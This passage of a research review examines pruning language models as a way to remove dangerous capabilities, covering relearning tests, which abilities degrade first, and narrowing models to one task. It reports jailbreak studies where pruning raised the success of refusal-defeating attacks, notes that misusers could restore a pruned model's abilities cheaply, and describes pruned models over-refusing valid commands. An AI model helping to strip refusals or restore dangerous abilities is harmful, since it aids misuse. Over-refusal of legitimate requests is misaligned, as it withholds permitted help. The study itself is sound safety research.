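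Self-Pruner's fitness score is perplexity on Wikipedia articles, so it favors candidates that predict real text well, whether or not they behave like the original model. Perplexity is a rather weak guide. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) found it unreliable for compressed models because it does not show whether they can write a coherent answer.

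The results of Huang and colleagues depended strongly on the size of the original model. These are their average accuracies on seven commonsense tests after halving each model, without recovery training:

| Model | Original | Half size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66.8 | 51.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.3 | 58.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 73.8 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.6 | 47.0 |

At a pruning rate of 30 per cent, Llama-2-70B lost only 0.8 points. In DarwinLM, halving Llama-3.1-70B without recovery training similarly lowered its average score only from 78.8 to 75.0. Such small losses are a problem for shrinking as a safety measure, because larger models are more likely to have dangerous capabilities. The tests are fairly easy, though, and harder ones might have shown bigger losses in these models.

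### What the fitness score rewards

DarwinLM matches the pruned model to the original twice, first block by block during pruning and then as a whole during the search. Neither step favours removing dangerous abilities over harmless ones.

The size limit can indirectly weaken some abilities that the calibration text doesn't use, but it affects harmless abilities, such as writing poetry, as much as dangerous ones, such as designing weapons. It also tends to preserve any ability that shares weights with a skill the text does use, and educational web pages probably use much of the biology, chemistry and programming that dangerous tasks require.

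Pruning can harm some abilities much more than others. In *EvoESAP*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a related search to remove whole experts from mixture-of-experts models. Their fitness score measures the overlap between the two models' predictions by adding up the smaller of P and Q for each token, so it too rewards copying. They ranked the experts using programming examples and ran the search on mathematics problems. With the best of their four ranking rules, a Qwen3 model that had lost half its experts kept 96 per cent of its scores in both programming and mathematics, but its creative writing score fell from 0.644 to 0.267.

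The choice of calibration text probably explains this pattern. The search had little to do with it, since removing the same number of experts from every layer gave almost the same pattern. This is discouraging for safety because a company that wanted a cheap programming assistant might well calibrate on code. The pruned model would then keep skills useful for cyberattacks while losing the ability to write stories.

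Evolutionary search works with any number that ranks the candidates, so a developer could add a penalty to the fitness score for doing well on a test of dangerous knowledge. None of these studies tried this. DarwinLM would be imprecise for this purpose because its stored blocks fix in advance which neurons to remove at each level, and the search decides only how much to cut from each block. It could remove a particular ability only if that ability depended on some blocks much more than the model's other skills did. The search would also be selecting for failure on a test, which is the weakest standard of removal.

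### Selection for retrainability

DarwinLM's search also conflicts with safety because it briefly trains the candidates in each generation and selects the one that then comes closest to the original model. This favors models that recover quickly, which is undesirable if the model must pass a relearning test.

How much this matters in practice depends on how strong the selection is, and the evidence suggests it is weak. Tang and colleagues ran the search on Llama-2-7B with and without the brief training. Immediately after pruning, the average scores over eight tests were 55.1 with it and 54.5 without. After a billion tokens of recovery training, they were 58.8 and 58.1. The gap hardly changed, although it should have widened if the search had found networks that were much easier to retrain. Tang and colleagues say the gap widens, but they base this on three of the eight tests.

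Pruned models retrain well even without such selection. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, trained a model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, pruned it to half its size with ShearedLlama's method, and trained it on 50 billion more. It averaged 65.9 per cent on eight tests. A network of the same shape trained from random weights reached 58.4 on the same 50 billion tokens and needed all 250 billion to reach 65.3. Starting from the surviving weights thus raised the score about as much as 200 billion more tokens of training.

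The MMLU scores of Llama-3.1-8B support the same conclusion. Straight after pruning, the model scored 28.5, barely above chance, and a tester might have concluded that its knowledge was gone. Training on ten billion tokens of general educational text then raised the score to 40.6. OLMo 7B, a larger model trained from scratch on 2.5 trillion tokens, scores 28.3 in the same set of results. The comparison is rough because the training texts differ, but the pruned model can hardly have learned so much from so little text. Most of the knowledge must have survived the pruning in a form that the model could not use, though some of the gain may also come from recovering the ability to handle multiple-choice questions.

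Restoring general performance can take even less training than this. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a half-size Llama-2-7B by training only a small set of added weights. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples raised the model's average on the commonsense tests from 51.4 to 59.8 per cent, recovering more than half of what it had lost.

Pruned models do not always recover with further training. ShearedLlama's MMLU score stayed close to chance through 50 billion tokens of training. But those tokens were general web text, and someone trying to restore a dangerous ability would train on material about that ability, as a relearning test does. ShearedLlama had also lost 60 per cent of its parameters, and heavier cuts seem to leave less to recover. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the advantage over a random start shrank as the pruning rate rose and had nearly vanished at 81 per cent. Cutting that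 deeply may destroy most of what could be recovered from the original weights, but the useful skills are lost too.

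## Which abilities shrinking damages first

Shrinking a model could make it safer without making it much less useful only if dangerous abilities were among the first to degrade. Most experiments measure ordinary skills, such as mathematics and operating software tools, which are only a rough guide to dangerous ones.

### Six abilities in four small models

Dhoka and colleagues removed whole layers from four models by different developers, each with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They chose layers whose output differed little from their input. Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B lost two of their 16 layers, SmolLM2-1.7B lost four of 24, and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost seven of 28. The cuts are unequal because the damage had to be substantial but still measurable. Removing four of Llama's layers, for example, left five of its six abilities at zero or at guessing level.

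The structured-output test requires the model to write data in JSON, a strict format that other programs can read. The function-calling test requires the name of a software tool and the right settings for it, which is how AI agents take actions. The other tests cover school mathematics, general knowledge (a sample of MMLU), instructions about the form of an answer, and safety refusal, which means declining unsafe requests while answering harmless ones. These are the chance-corrected retentions straight after pruning:

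| Ability | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Structured output | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Knowledge | −0.05 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Safety refusal | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Instruction following | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

Every model retained at most 7 per cent of its original scores in function calling and mathematics, but between 29 and 64 per cent of its score in safety refusal. Lighter cuts also badly damaged mathematics performance. With one layer removed, Llama retained 35 per cent of its mathematics score and at least 75 per cent of every other score.

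To measure how far the four models agreed on the order of damage, Dhoka and colleagues used Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when they show no agreement. The calculation adds up each ability's ranks across the models. If S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average, then for m models and n abilities, apart from a small adjustment for ties,

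W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

Correcting for guessing lowers W from 0.92, which is close to full agreement among the models, to 0.62 (S = 173.5). Knowledge accounts for much of the change. In raw scores it was one of the two least damaged abilities in every model, but after correction it was the most damaged in Llama and the least damaged in SmolLM2. Its rank in Llama and OLMo is unreliable because both models scored close to chance on it even before pruning. Function calling and mathematics suffer badly in every model, but the order of the other abilities varies.

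### Broken answers that look like lost knowledge

The tests also differ in how strictly they are graded. A function call with a missing bracket scores zero, even if the model chose the right tool. The knowledge test compares only the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, so a model that can no longer write a sentence may still do well. After pruning, Llama produced readable JSON for 10 per cent of the structured-output prompts and a readable call for 6 per cent of the function-calling prompts. For Qwen the figures were 16 per cent and zero. Most of these failures are therefore weak evidence about whether the model could still choose the right tool.

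Salim and colleagues found that a different ability, instruction following, collapsed first when they removed attention heads and neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At 30 per cent sparsity, the instruction-following score had fallen from 0.74 to 0.41, and the model had largely lost the ability to write valid JSON. Accuracy on knowledge and reasoning questions fell more slowly and was still above half its original level at 50 per cent sparsity.

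Guessing probably explains part of that gap, since most of the knowledge questions are multiple-choice. Although instruction following is fragile, it isn't always the first ability to fail. In a separate set of runs by Salim and colleagues, a model pruned by 30 per cent kept 70 per cent of its instruction-following score, but only about 40 per cent of its above-chance score on general knowledge and science, and 6 per cent of its score in mathematics.

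Salim and colleagues argue that much of the apparent loss of skill is a failure to respond coherently. To solve a school mathematics problem, a model has to interpret the question, recall a method, carry out each step, and stop with the answer in the expected place. The test scores only the final number, so a failure at any of these stages looks the same as having no mathematical knowledge. One problem was to find a person's age from its relation to the ages of two others. The intact model solved it in three short steps, while the half-size model wrote a long string of added threes and answered 9.

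They counted such answers by checking for phrases stuck in a loop and by using a file-compression program, since repetitive text compresses unusually well. The share of broken answers to the mathematics problems rose from 0.3 per cent in the intact model to 27 per cent at 50 per cent sparsity. This supports their argument only in part, because about 70 per cent of the failures at that sparsity were coherent but wrong answers. The true share of broken answers may be higher, because these methods miss nonsense that doesn't repeat itself.

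Training one half-size pruned model to follow instructions raised its instruction-following score from 0.31 to 0.40, but its mathematics score fell from 0.20 to 0.18. This suggests that incoherence was not the main reason for its poor mathematics. However, the training was light, at 1.5 million tokens with a low learning rate, and longer training might have done more.

The distinction matters more than the exact percentage in a safety test. A model that fails questions about weapons only because it cannot put together an answer meets at most the weakest standard of removal.

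### How the method changes the order

How early pruning damages mathematical ability can depend on the calibration data. Salim and colleagues pruned the same model by 10 per cent using two kinds of calibration data, with only 32 examples of each. The mathematics score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 when the examples came from ordinary books, but only to 0.71 when they were mathematics problems. At 30 per cent sparsity, the scores were 0.04 with the books and 0.51 with the mathematics problems. The calibration text mattered as much here as it did for the Qwen3 model that kept its programming ability but lost its creative writing ability.

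Which abilities suffer also depends on the rule for ranking neurons. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, removed the neurons whose incoming weights covered the narrowest range of values. Cutting 10 per cent of the feed-forward neurons from a Llama model with three billion parameters reduced its mathematics score from 0.268 to 0.142 and its MMLU score from 0.561 to 0.433, while its instruction-following score rose from 0.094 to 0.131. These were base models, which had not been trained to follow requests, so they had little of that ability to lose. Three other ranking rules wrecked a smaller Llama model at the same pruning rate, and Martra regards the pattern as specific to this rule.

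Tool use can also survive heavy pruning if the model is then retrained for the specific task. Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, pruned four Qwen models and retrained them to control household devices. They removed 70 per cent of the experts from a mixture-of-experts model, shrinking it from 35 billion parameters to about 12.5 billion. Its accuracy fell by only 0.37 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The ordinary, dense models tolerated a 10 per cent cut in most cases but failed sharply after larger ones. Their accuracy fell faster in choosing the right value, such as a brightness level, than in choosing which setting to change. At 50 per cent pruning, the drops were 20.7 and 14.5 points respectively.

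Pruning harms performance more on longer tasks. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, tested models that had been pruned or quantized (stored with lower-precision weights) but not retrained. Most methods reduced the ability to plan a sequence of steps by less than 5 per cent. But on tasks that took many turns, such as text adventures and simulated science experiments, most of the compressed models did substantially worse. Compression again damaged JSON output more than plain text.

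### What recovery training restores

Dhoka and colleagues also measured how much of the damage they could repair. They trained the shrunken models on answers written by the original model, keeping only those that passed a check, such as being valid JSON or having the correct final number. In the simplest version, they divided a million tokens equally among six kinds of exercise, one for each ability except knowledge and one general set. This takes only a few hundred updates, and most of the Llama and Qwen runs used laptop graphics cards. The table shows the share of its original score that each model reached after this training and after a longer course.

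| Model | Function calling, 1 million tokens | Function calling, 4.48 million | Mathematics, 1 million | Mathematics, 4.48 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

Function calling had fallen to almost nothing, but a short course of training restored most of it in three of the four models. Mathematics recovered more slowly but was still improving when the longer course ended. The training exercises closely resembled the tests, so recovery on other tasks may be smaller.

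The longer course served as a check on a more elaborate method, in which a planner divides the training among the exercises. The planner first ran 21 short trials, fitted a recovery curve to each ability and then allocated a budget of a million tokens. At equal budgets, this raised mathematics scores in Llama and OLMo, though only the OLMo result held up after accounting for random variation between training runs. The trials used another 3.48 million tokens. When Dhoka and colleagues divided the same total equally among the exercises, the result matched or beat the planned version in all four models. In SmolLM2, mathematics reached 34 per cent of its original score with the long, unplanned course and 10 per cent with the planned one.

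The planner failed because its trials were too short. Based on those trials, it estimated that SmolLM2 could regain only about 4 per cent of its original mathematics score, and so gave mathematics a small share of the budget. A relearning test can go wrong in the same way. If a tester trains a pruned model briefly and stops after seeing almost no progress, they might conclude that an ability is gone when it is only slow to return.

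The choice of which weights to train can also mislead a tester. In Llama, training only the last three layers recovered about as much ability as adding small sets of trainable weights to every layer. It recovered less in the other three models. In Qwen, the weakest ability reached only 6 per cent of its original score, compared with 21 per cent when training covered every layer.

### Refusal of harmful requests

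An early study suggested that pruning might make models more likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) wrote 225 harmful tasks and put each one into ten jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They pruned three models by setting 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the weights in their attention layers to zero. Llama-2 Chat refused more often at 10 and 20 per cent, with an average gain of 8.5 per cent across five categories of harm, but at 30 per cent it refused less often than the unpruned model. Mistral, which refused least often before pruning, showed no improvement.

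Scores on ordinary tests hardly changed, so Llama's extra refusals did not come from a general loss of ability. Hasan and colleagues suggest that light pruning makes a model less easily distracted by the story surrounding a harmful request. They also tried an automated attack on ten requests. It succeeded on four with the unpruned model, none at 30 per cent sparsity and four at 40 per cent. With so few requests, the dip at 30 per cent may be due to chance.

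Later tests mostly suggest the opposite. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned half the weights of two Llama models. With a method that takes the network's activity into account, plain harmful requests succeeded 17 per cent of the time on Llama-2, compared with 16 per cent before pruning. When the requests included strings of text designed to defeat refusals, pruning raised the success rate from 9 to 24 per cent on Llama-2 and from 1 to 13 per cent on Llama-3. When they instead removed the smallest weights of Llama-2, plain requests succeeded 60 per cent of the time. But they counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and some of those answers may have been gibberish.

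Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, avoided this problem by having another model judge whether each answer was coherent. They tested LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which accepts images and text, on harmful requests at several levels of pruning.

| Weights removed | Coherent refusal | Incoherent answer | Coherent harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
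| None | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 10% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
| 20% | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% |
| 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |

Refusals fell at every step, with no early improvement like the one in Llama-2 Chat. At 50 per cent, the model gave fewer harmful answers than before pruning, but only because more than a fifth of its answers no longer made sense. Among the coherent answers, the harmful share rose from 61 to 72 per cent.

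Pruning can also create the opposite illusion by making a model refuse too much. In the smart-home experiments, Qwen3-4B rejected 7.7 per cent of valid commands before pruning and 56 or 81 per cent after 50 per cent pruning, depending on the method. The version that rejected 81 per cent also declined 99.9 per cent of impossible commands. As Zhang and colleagues point out, it would look robust on a test consisting only of such commands.

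Some of the damage to refusal is avoidable. When Chhabra and Khalili used harmful requests and the model's refusals as calibration data, the success rate of the attacks with added text fell from 24 to 13 per cent on Llama-2 and from 13 to 4 per cent on Llama-3. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that protects the parts of the network most involved in refusal. At a pruning rate of 30 per cent, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 21.6 per cent of the time with this protection and 35.3 per cent without it.

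### Weaker agents that refuse less

Losing tool use and mathematics early would limit what a model can do on its own. Even moderate damage matters in long tasks, because errors accumulate. An agent that makes each tool call correctly 95 per cent of the time and cannot fix its mistakes would complete a 20-call task 36 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent accuracy per call, it would complete the task 12 per cent of the time. A pruned model might therefore be much worse at carrying out a cyberattack, which takes many steps, but still fairly good at answering single questions about one.

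When a harm requires only advice, the user does the work and exercises the judgement, so the model needs only enough knowledge and coherence to help. The evidence on whether knowledge survives shrinking is mixed. SmolLM2 kept two thirds of its above-chance score on general knowledge, whereas DarwinLM's version of Llama-3.1-8B lost three fifths. Where the knowledge survives, weaker refusals make it easier to obtain. The four small models refused between 66 and 97 per cent of unsafe requests before pruning, and between 29 and 51 per cent after. Dhoka and colleagues counted refusals by looking for standard phrases and did not check whether the other answers were harmful, so some of the drop may reflect broken output.

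Developers are also most likely to repair the damage that limits autonomous action, since an assistant that cannot use tools is hard to sell. The model's tendency to refuse unsafe requests may not recover at the same time. For Qwen, the planner put no safety examples into the recovery training. Function calling returned to 58 per cent of its original score, but the model refused only 50 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 97 per cent before pruning. Its overall safety score barely changed because the score also counts answers to harmless requests, and the model refused 6 per cent of those, down from 51 per cent.

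A careful developer can include safety examples and report the two refusal rates separately, but someone who downloads the pruned model to misuse it can restore its tool use on a laptop without them.

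## Shrinking a general model to one task

A developer who wants a model for one task, such as writing Python, can run a general model on examples of that task and prune the parts those examples do not use. This could remove even unforeseen dangerous abilities, without anyone having to collect dangerous material to test for them. The smaller model is also cheaper to run, so developers have a commercial reason to make it. Michaud and colleagues add that a system needs a wide range of skills to act on its own in the world, so people might find it easier to stay in control of many narrow tools than of a few general models.

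Shrinking a general model to one task, such as Python, works only if the network stores that skill in different neurons from others, such as chemistry. Michaud and colleagues studied this on a toy problem where they knew exactly which skills each network had. They also used it to examine why a developer should start from a general model instead of training a narrow one from scratch.

### Why narrow training can fail

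The toy problem is about parity. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Each input begins with control bits, which determine which of the remaining bits, the task bits, count towards the answer. Take a small version with three control bits and nine task bits, in which each control bit stands for a different group of three task bits. If the task bits are 110 100 111, the answers are:

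| Control bits | Task bits that count | Number of 1s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 2 | 0 |
| 010 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | 111 | 3 | 1 |
| 111 | 110 100 111 | 6 | 0 |

The last row is a composite task, the parity of all nine bits. The answers to the three simple tasks are 0, 1 and 1, and their parity is 0, the same as the parity of all nine bits. A network that has learned the simple tasks therefore only has to combine three numbers. Otherwise, it has to learn how to use all nine bits at once with almost no feedback on partial progress, because a rule that uses eight of the nine bits is right only half the time.

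The main experiment used four control bits and 64 task bits. Each control bit stood for four task bits, so the composite task was to find the parity of 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one, and 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples. When they trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, none learned it within two billion examples, even though they saw five times as many composite examples.

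The networks that succeeded had two hidden layers (layers between input and output), so they could solve the simple tasks in the first and combine the answers in the second. Networks with one hidden layer learned more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded, which fits this explanation.

Michaud and colleagues call the problem fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad collection of text. Some narrow systems can clearly be built directly. But where a skill depends on broad training, somebody must first build the general model, including its dangerous abilities, and keep it secure. Cutting a narrow model out of it limits what users of the narrow model can do, but the general model is as dangerous as before.

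### Scoring neurons on one task

To decide what to prune, Michaud and colleagues give each neuron an ablation score, which measures how much the network's error on the wanted task changes without that neuron:

score(g) = | average loss with g − average loss without g |

Here g is a neuron together with its incoming and outgoing weights, and the loss is the measure of error that training reduces. Both averages cover only examples of the wanted task. Pruning removes the lowest-scoring neurons first.

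Computing the exact score means testing the network again for every neuron, which takes too long for a large model. For language models they therefore use an estimate, called an attribution score:

estimated score(g) = | Σ (∂L/∂w × w) |, summed over the weights w in g

The term ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Multiplying it by w predicts the effect of setting the weight to zero, assuming the loss changes at a constant rate. One calculation of these rates is enough for all the neurons.

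Neither score accounts for other tasks, so a neuron that the wanted task depends on will stay even if it also supports an unwanted one.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of parity tasks, each with three simple tasks and their composite. They then tried to make the networks keep one composite task and lose the other. Pruning quickly reduced accuracy on the task they wanted to keep, but 1,000 steps of further training could restore it. That is too little training to learn the task from scratch, so part of the mechanism for it must have survived pruning.

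In many networks, brief training brought back some of the unwanted task even after the heaviest pruning from which the wanted task could still recover to 98 per cent accuracy. Some neurons had high scores for tasks in both families, so pruning could not separate the two. The result depended heavily on a network's random starting weights, and in some networks the same procedure removed the unwanted task completely. A developer would therefore have to test each pruned model.

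### A penalty that separates skills

Michaud and colleagues got much better results by training the network further before pruning it. They used only the wanted task and added a penalty called the group lasso:

R = Σ √(Σ w²)

The inner sum covers the weights of one neuron, and the outer sum covers all the neurons. Training then minimises

loss on the wanted task + λ × R

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It pulls each neuron's weights towards zero, and the pull does not weaken as the weights get smaller. Neurons that do nothing for the wanted task have nothing to resist it, so they shrink until they are negligible. A more common penalty, the sum of the squared weights, pulls less and less as the weights shrink and tends to leave many small ones behind.

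The group lasso also discourages a network from spreading one job over several neurons. A neuron with one incoming weight of 3 and one outgoing weight of 4 multiplies a positive input by 12, and its penalty is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Two neurons with incoming weights of 3 and outgoing weights of 2 together give the same result, but their combined penalty is 2 × √(3² + 2²), or about 7.2, so the network can lower its penalty by using one neuron instead.

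After 10,000 steps of training with the penalty, Michaud and colleagues could prune the parity network more heavily without losing the wanted task, and they could not recover the unwanted task at any level of sparsity. Because this was true even with light pruning, the training had probably removed the unwanted skill before any pruning took place.

This is the best evidence that narrowing can work, and it comes close to the strictest standard of removal, which allows retraining. But the retraining was too brief for even a new network to learn the composite task, so a longer test would be needed to show that the old network had no advantage over a new one. The network was also tiny, and the two families of tasks had no task bits in common. Real skills, such as chemistry and medicine, overlap much more.

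### Narrowing a language model to Python

Michaud and colleagues next compared pruning with training a small specialist from scratch and with distillation, which trains a new model (the student) to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). The first task was to recognise even digits in images of handwritten digits. At a given size, pruned networks needed less training data than the others to reach 97 per cent accuracy. Pruning could also reach this accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which the other methods could not do consistently.

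For language models, the task to preserve was predicting the next token in Python files. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, removing 50 to 95 per cent of its neurons and 50 to 90 per cent of the dimensions of its residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. They then trained the pruned models on more Python. For a given size and amount of training data, these models predicted Python substantially better than models trained from scratch or distilled from the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

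They call this finding tentative, partly because they did not tune the training settings for each model size. The comparison counts only the new training data, although the pruned models kept some of what Llama-3.2-1B had learned in its original training and the others started from random weights. This is fair for a developer who already has a general model.

They also tried the group lasso on Llama-3.2-1B. It made the model easier to prune, but plain pruning followed by recovery training was more efficient, so they used that for the main comparison. This left out the step that had removed the unwanted skill from the parity networks, and a developer interested only in efficiency would probably leave it out too.

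### Random pruning works as well

Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B at random. At first the randomly pruned models did worse than those pruned by attribution score, but recovery training closed the gap. In one comparison, they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the residual dimensions. After 5,365 training steps, the model pruned by score had returned to the original's loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301.

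If the model's Python ability had been located in a particular set of neurons, random pruning would have destroyed about half of them, and recovery should have been slower. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the relevant features do not seem to divide into "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, at least not in a way that is detectable with attribution scores. Inaccurate score estimates may be part of the problem. The logarithms of the estimated and true scores had a correlation of 0.80 across neurons but only 0.05 across residual dimensions, so using the scores to choose which dimensions to remove was close to choosing at random.

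Under either explanation, narrowing is less likely to work. If a random half of the neurons is enough to rebuild a model's Python skills, the half chosen for Python may also be enough to rebuild its chemistry skills. Recovery training on Python might make the model forget some chemistry, but the choice of neurons would have contributed little to that loss.

Michaud and colleagues showed that pruning is a good way to keep a wanted skill in a small model, but outside the parity problem they did not measure whether the unwanted skills had gone. They acknowledge that they tested the language models only on Python and the digit networks only on even digits, so the experiments do not show how much chemistry, or anything else, the Python models kept.

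### Translation specialists

Mixture-of-experts models might be easier to narrow because their experts are already separate blocks. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) cut GPT-OSS-20B down to a translator. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers with 32 experts each and uses four experts per layer for each token.

They had the model translate a set of passages and recorded how much weight it gave each expert. They then removed the experts with the least weight, keeping more experts in the layers whose activity differed most between languages. They trained the most heavily pruned models further on 10,000 translations by the original model to recover lost performance. The scores below are automatic ratings of translation quality from 0 to 1, averaged over translations between English and five other languages.

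| Experts removed | Parameters left | Recovery training | Translation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 billion | None | 0.942 |
| 50% | 11.3 billion | None | 0.930 |
| 68.75% | 7.8 billion | None | 0.859 |
| 68.75% | 7.8 billion | 10,000 examples | 0.904 |
| 75% | 6.6 billion | 10,000 examples | 0.902 |
| 87.5% | 4.2 billion | 10,000 examples | 0.871 |

With 87.5 per cent of its experts removed and no recovery training, the model produced no usable translations. After a short period of training, it translated reasonably well, though noticeably worse out of English than into it.

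In a separate test without recovery training, removing half the experts lowered the score from 0.883 to 0.864 when Martin and colleagues chose them by weight, and to 0.377 when they chose at random. This is consistent with the result for Python, where random pruning also did worse until the models had further training. Experts chosen using German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic also worked for Russian, Spanish and Mandarin, so the remaining network could translate in general.

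Martin and colleagues state that they tested only translation, so nobody knows what else the small models can do. They suggest that the remaining experts also help the models follow instructions, format answers and represent meaning independently of language, all of which are useful for many other tasks.

The number of experts removed is not good evidence that a model has lost its other skills. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) describes removing about half the experts from GPT-OSS, using general text for calibration, with no loss of performance and a similar pattern across subjects. A translator with half its experts removed may therefore keep its other abilities, and only testing those abilities can show whether it has. Removing 87.5 per cent must do more damage, but the same tests would be needed to find out which abilities it affects.

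### Neurons for mathematics and code

*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* did look at what happened outside the wanted task, though only indirectly. It started with Qwen models already specialised in mathematics or programming, in sizes of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each neuron received a selectivity score:

selectivity = (average activity on the wanted task − average activity on other tasks) / standard deviation

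The other tasks were answering questions about a passage and everyday conversation. Neurons with the lowest scores went first. The 7-billion-parameter models gave these results, in percentages of problems solved:

| Neurons removed | Mathematics | Mathematics after fine-tuning | Code | Code after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | – | 85.4 | – |
| 20% | 85.7 | 88.3 | 65.9 | 78.1 |
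| 35% | 57.9 | 73.8 | 43.3 | 68.3 |

Performance on the target task dropped well before most of the network had been removed. One reason is that the score measures the difference in a neuron's activity between tasks, not how useful the neuron is. Suppose the activity of two neurons varies equally, but one averages 0.5 on mathematics and 0.8 on other tasks, while the other averages 0.1 and 0.4. They get the same score, although the first is much more active on mathematics.

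The same study also removed neurons in the opposite order, starting with those most specific to the wanted task. Performance on that task collapsed completely after about 10 per cent of the neurons were removed, while answers to the other tasks stayed fairly close to the original model's. This is evidence that some neurons are specialised, and it suggests that pruning might be better at removing one chosen skill than at removing all the others. But the collapsed models often produced repetitive or meaningless text, so they may still have had the underlying knowledge. The study reports fine-tuning results only for the models pruned in the normal order.

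Pruning in the normal order changed answers to the other tasks more than random or reverse-order pruning did, which is the aim of narrowing. However, the study measured how similar in meaning the pruned model's answers were to the original model's, using 200 prompts per task, and did not check whether they were correct. This measure could count a correct answer in different words as damage and miss a wrong answer that closely resembled the original. The study also did not test whether training could restore the model's abilities on the other tasks.

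It also did not count code as an unwanted task for the mathematics models, or mathematics as one for the code models, because earlier research suggested that the two skills share underlying structures.

### Measuring what was meant to disappear

Two other studies of mixture-of-experts models did measure performance outside the wanted field. *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues, 2026) used 128 biomedical examples to choose experts in four models. It then tested the pruned models, without recovery training, on biomedicine and on a general set covering instruction following, school mathematics, programming and MMLU.

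General performance began to fall immediately in all four models. GPT-OSS-20B lost an average of 32.4 per cent of its general score after one expert in eight was removed. Its biomedical writing declined much less, and the best methods preserved nearly all of its biomedical performance even after removing half the experts. The choice of calibration text accounted for much of the general loss. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed three quarters of the experts from another model, Qwen3.6-35B, it averaged 0.387 on the general tests with biomedical calibration alone and 0.597 when they added general examples.

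Pruning a model for one field can damage its performance in other fields faster than in the chosen one. But GPT-OSS-20B kept about two thirds of its general performance after the first cut, and these tests did not include retraining. Biomedicine, the field the pruning was meant to preserve, is also one of the fields that worry people most, because of its connection with biological weapons.

*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) provides some evidence on retraining. Jha used mostly programming examples to choose which experts to remove from Qwen3.6-35B, and measured general ability by perplexity on ordinary chat (lower is better).

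| Version | Coding problems solved | Perplexity on general chat |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.0% | 5.2 |
| Half the experts removed | 89.6% | 12.0 |
| Three quarters removed | 78.7% | 30.9 |
| Three quarters removed, then retrained | 84.1% | 9.4 |

The retraining used 1,863 of the original model's answers, mostly about programming, and took less than three hours on one desktop machine. It undid most of the damage to general chat without changing the surviving experts, although Jha had intended it only to repair the coding. About 30 per cent of the prompts available for retraining were general, which probably helped. A developer could leave those out, but anyone who later obtained the weights could train on whatever they liked.

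In another of Jha's experiments, a version with half its experts removed at random had lower perplexity on code than the original, but solved only 31 per cent of the coding problems. Because perplexity can be such a poor guide to ability, neither the earlier rise nor the fall from 30.9 to 9.4 proves that particular general skills were lost or regained.

Jha also tried selecting experts more precisely, by favouring those that mattered much more for programming than for general text. With half the experts left, the resulting model solved only 20 per cent of the problems. It had lost experts that are heavily used for every kind of text, including programming. A useful specialist has to keep these shared experts, along with any other abilities they support.

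### Building models that come apart

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured how many important neurons different subjects share. In six models, they identified the 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer that contributed most to a given kind of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons. Samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent, which is two to four times the roughly 6 per cent expected by chance. Skills are therefore only partly separate. Zhou and colleagues found that each expert tends to contain neurons for several subjects, so removing whole experts is a crude way to remove a subject.

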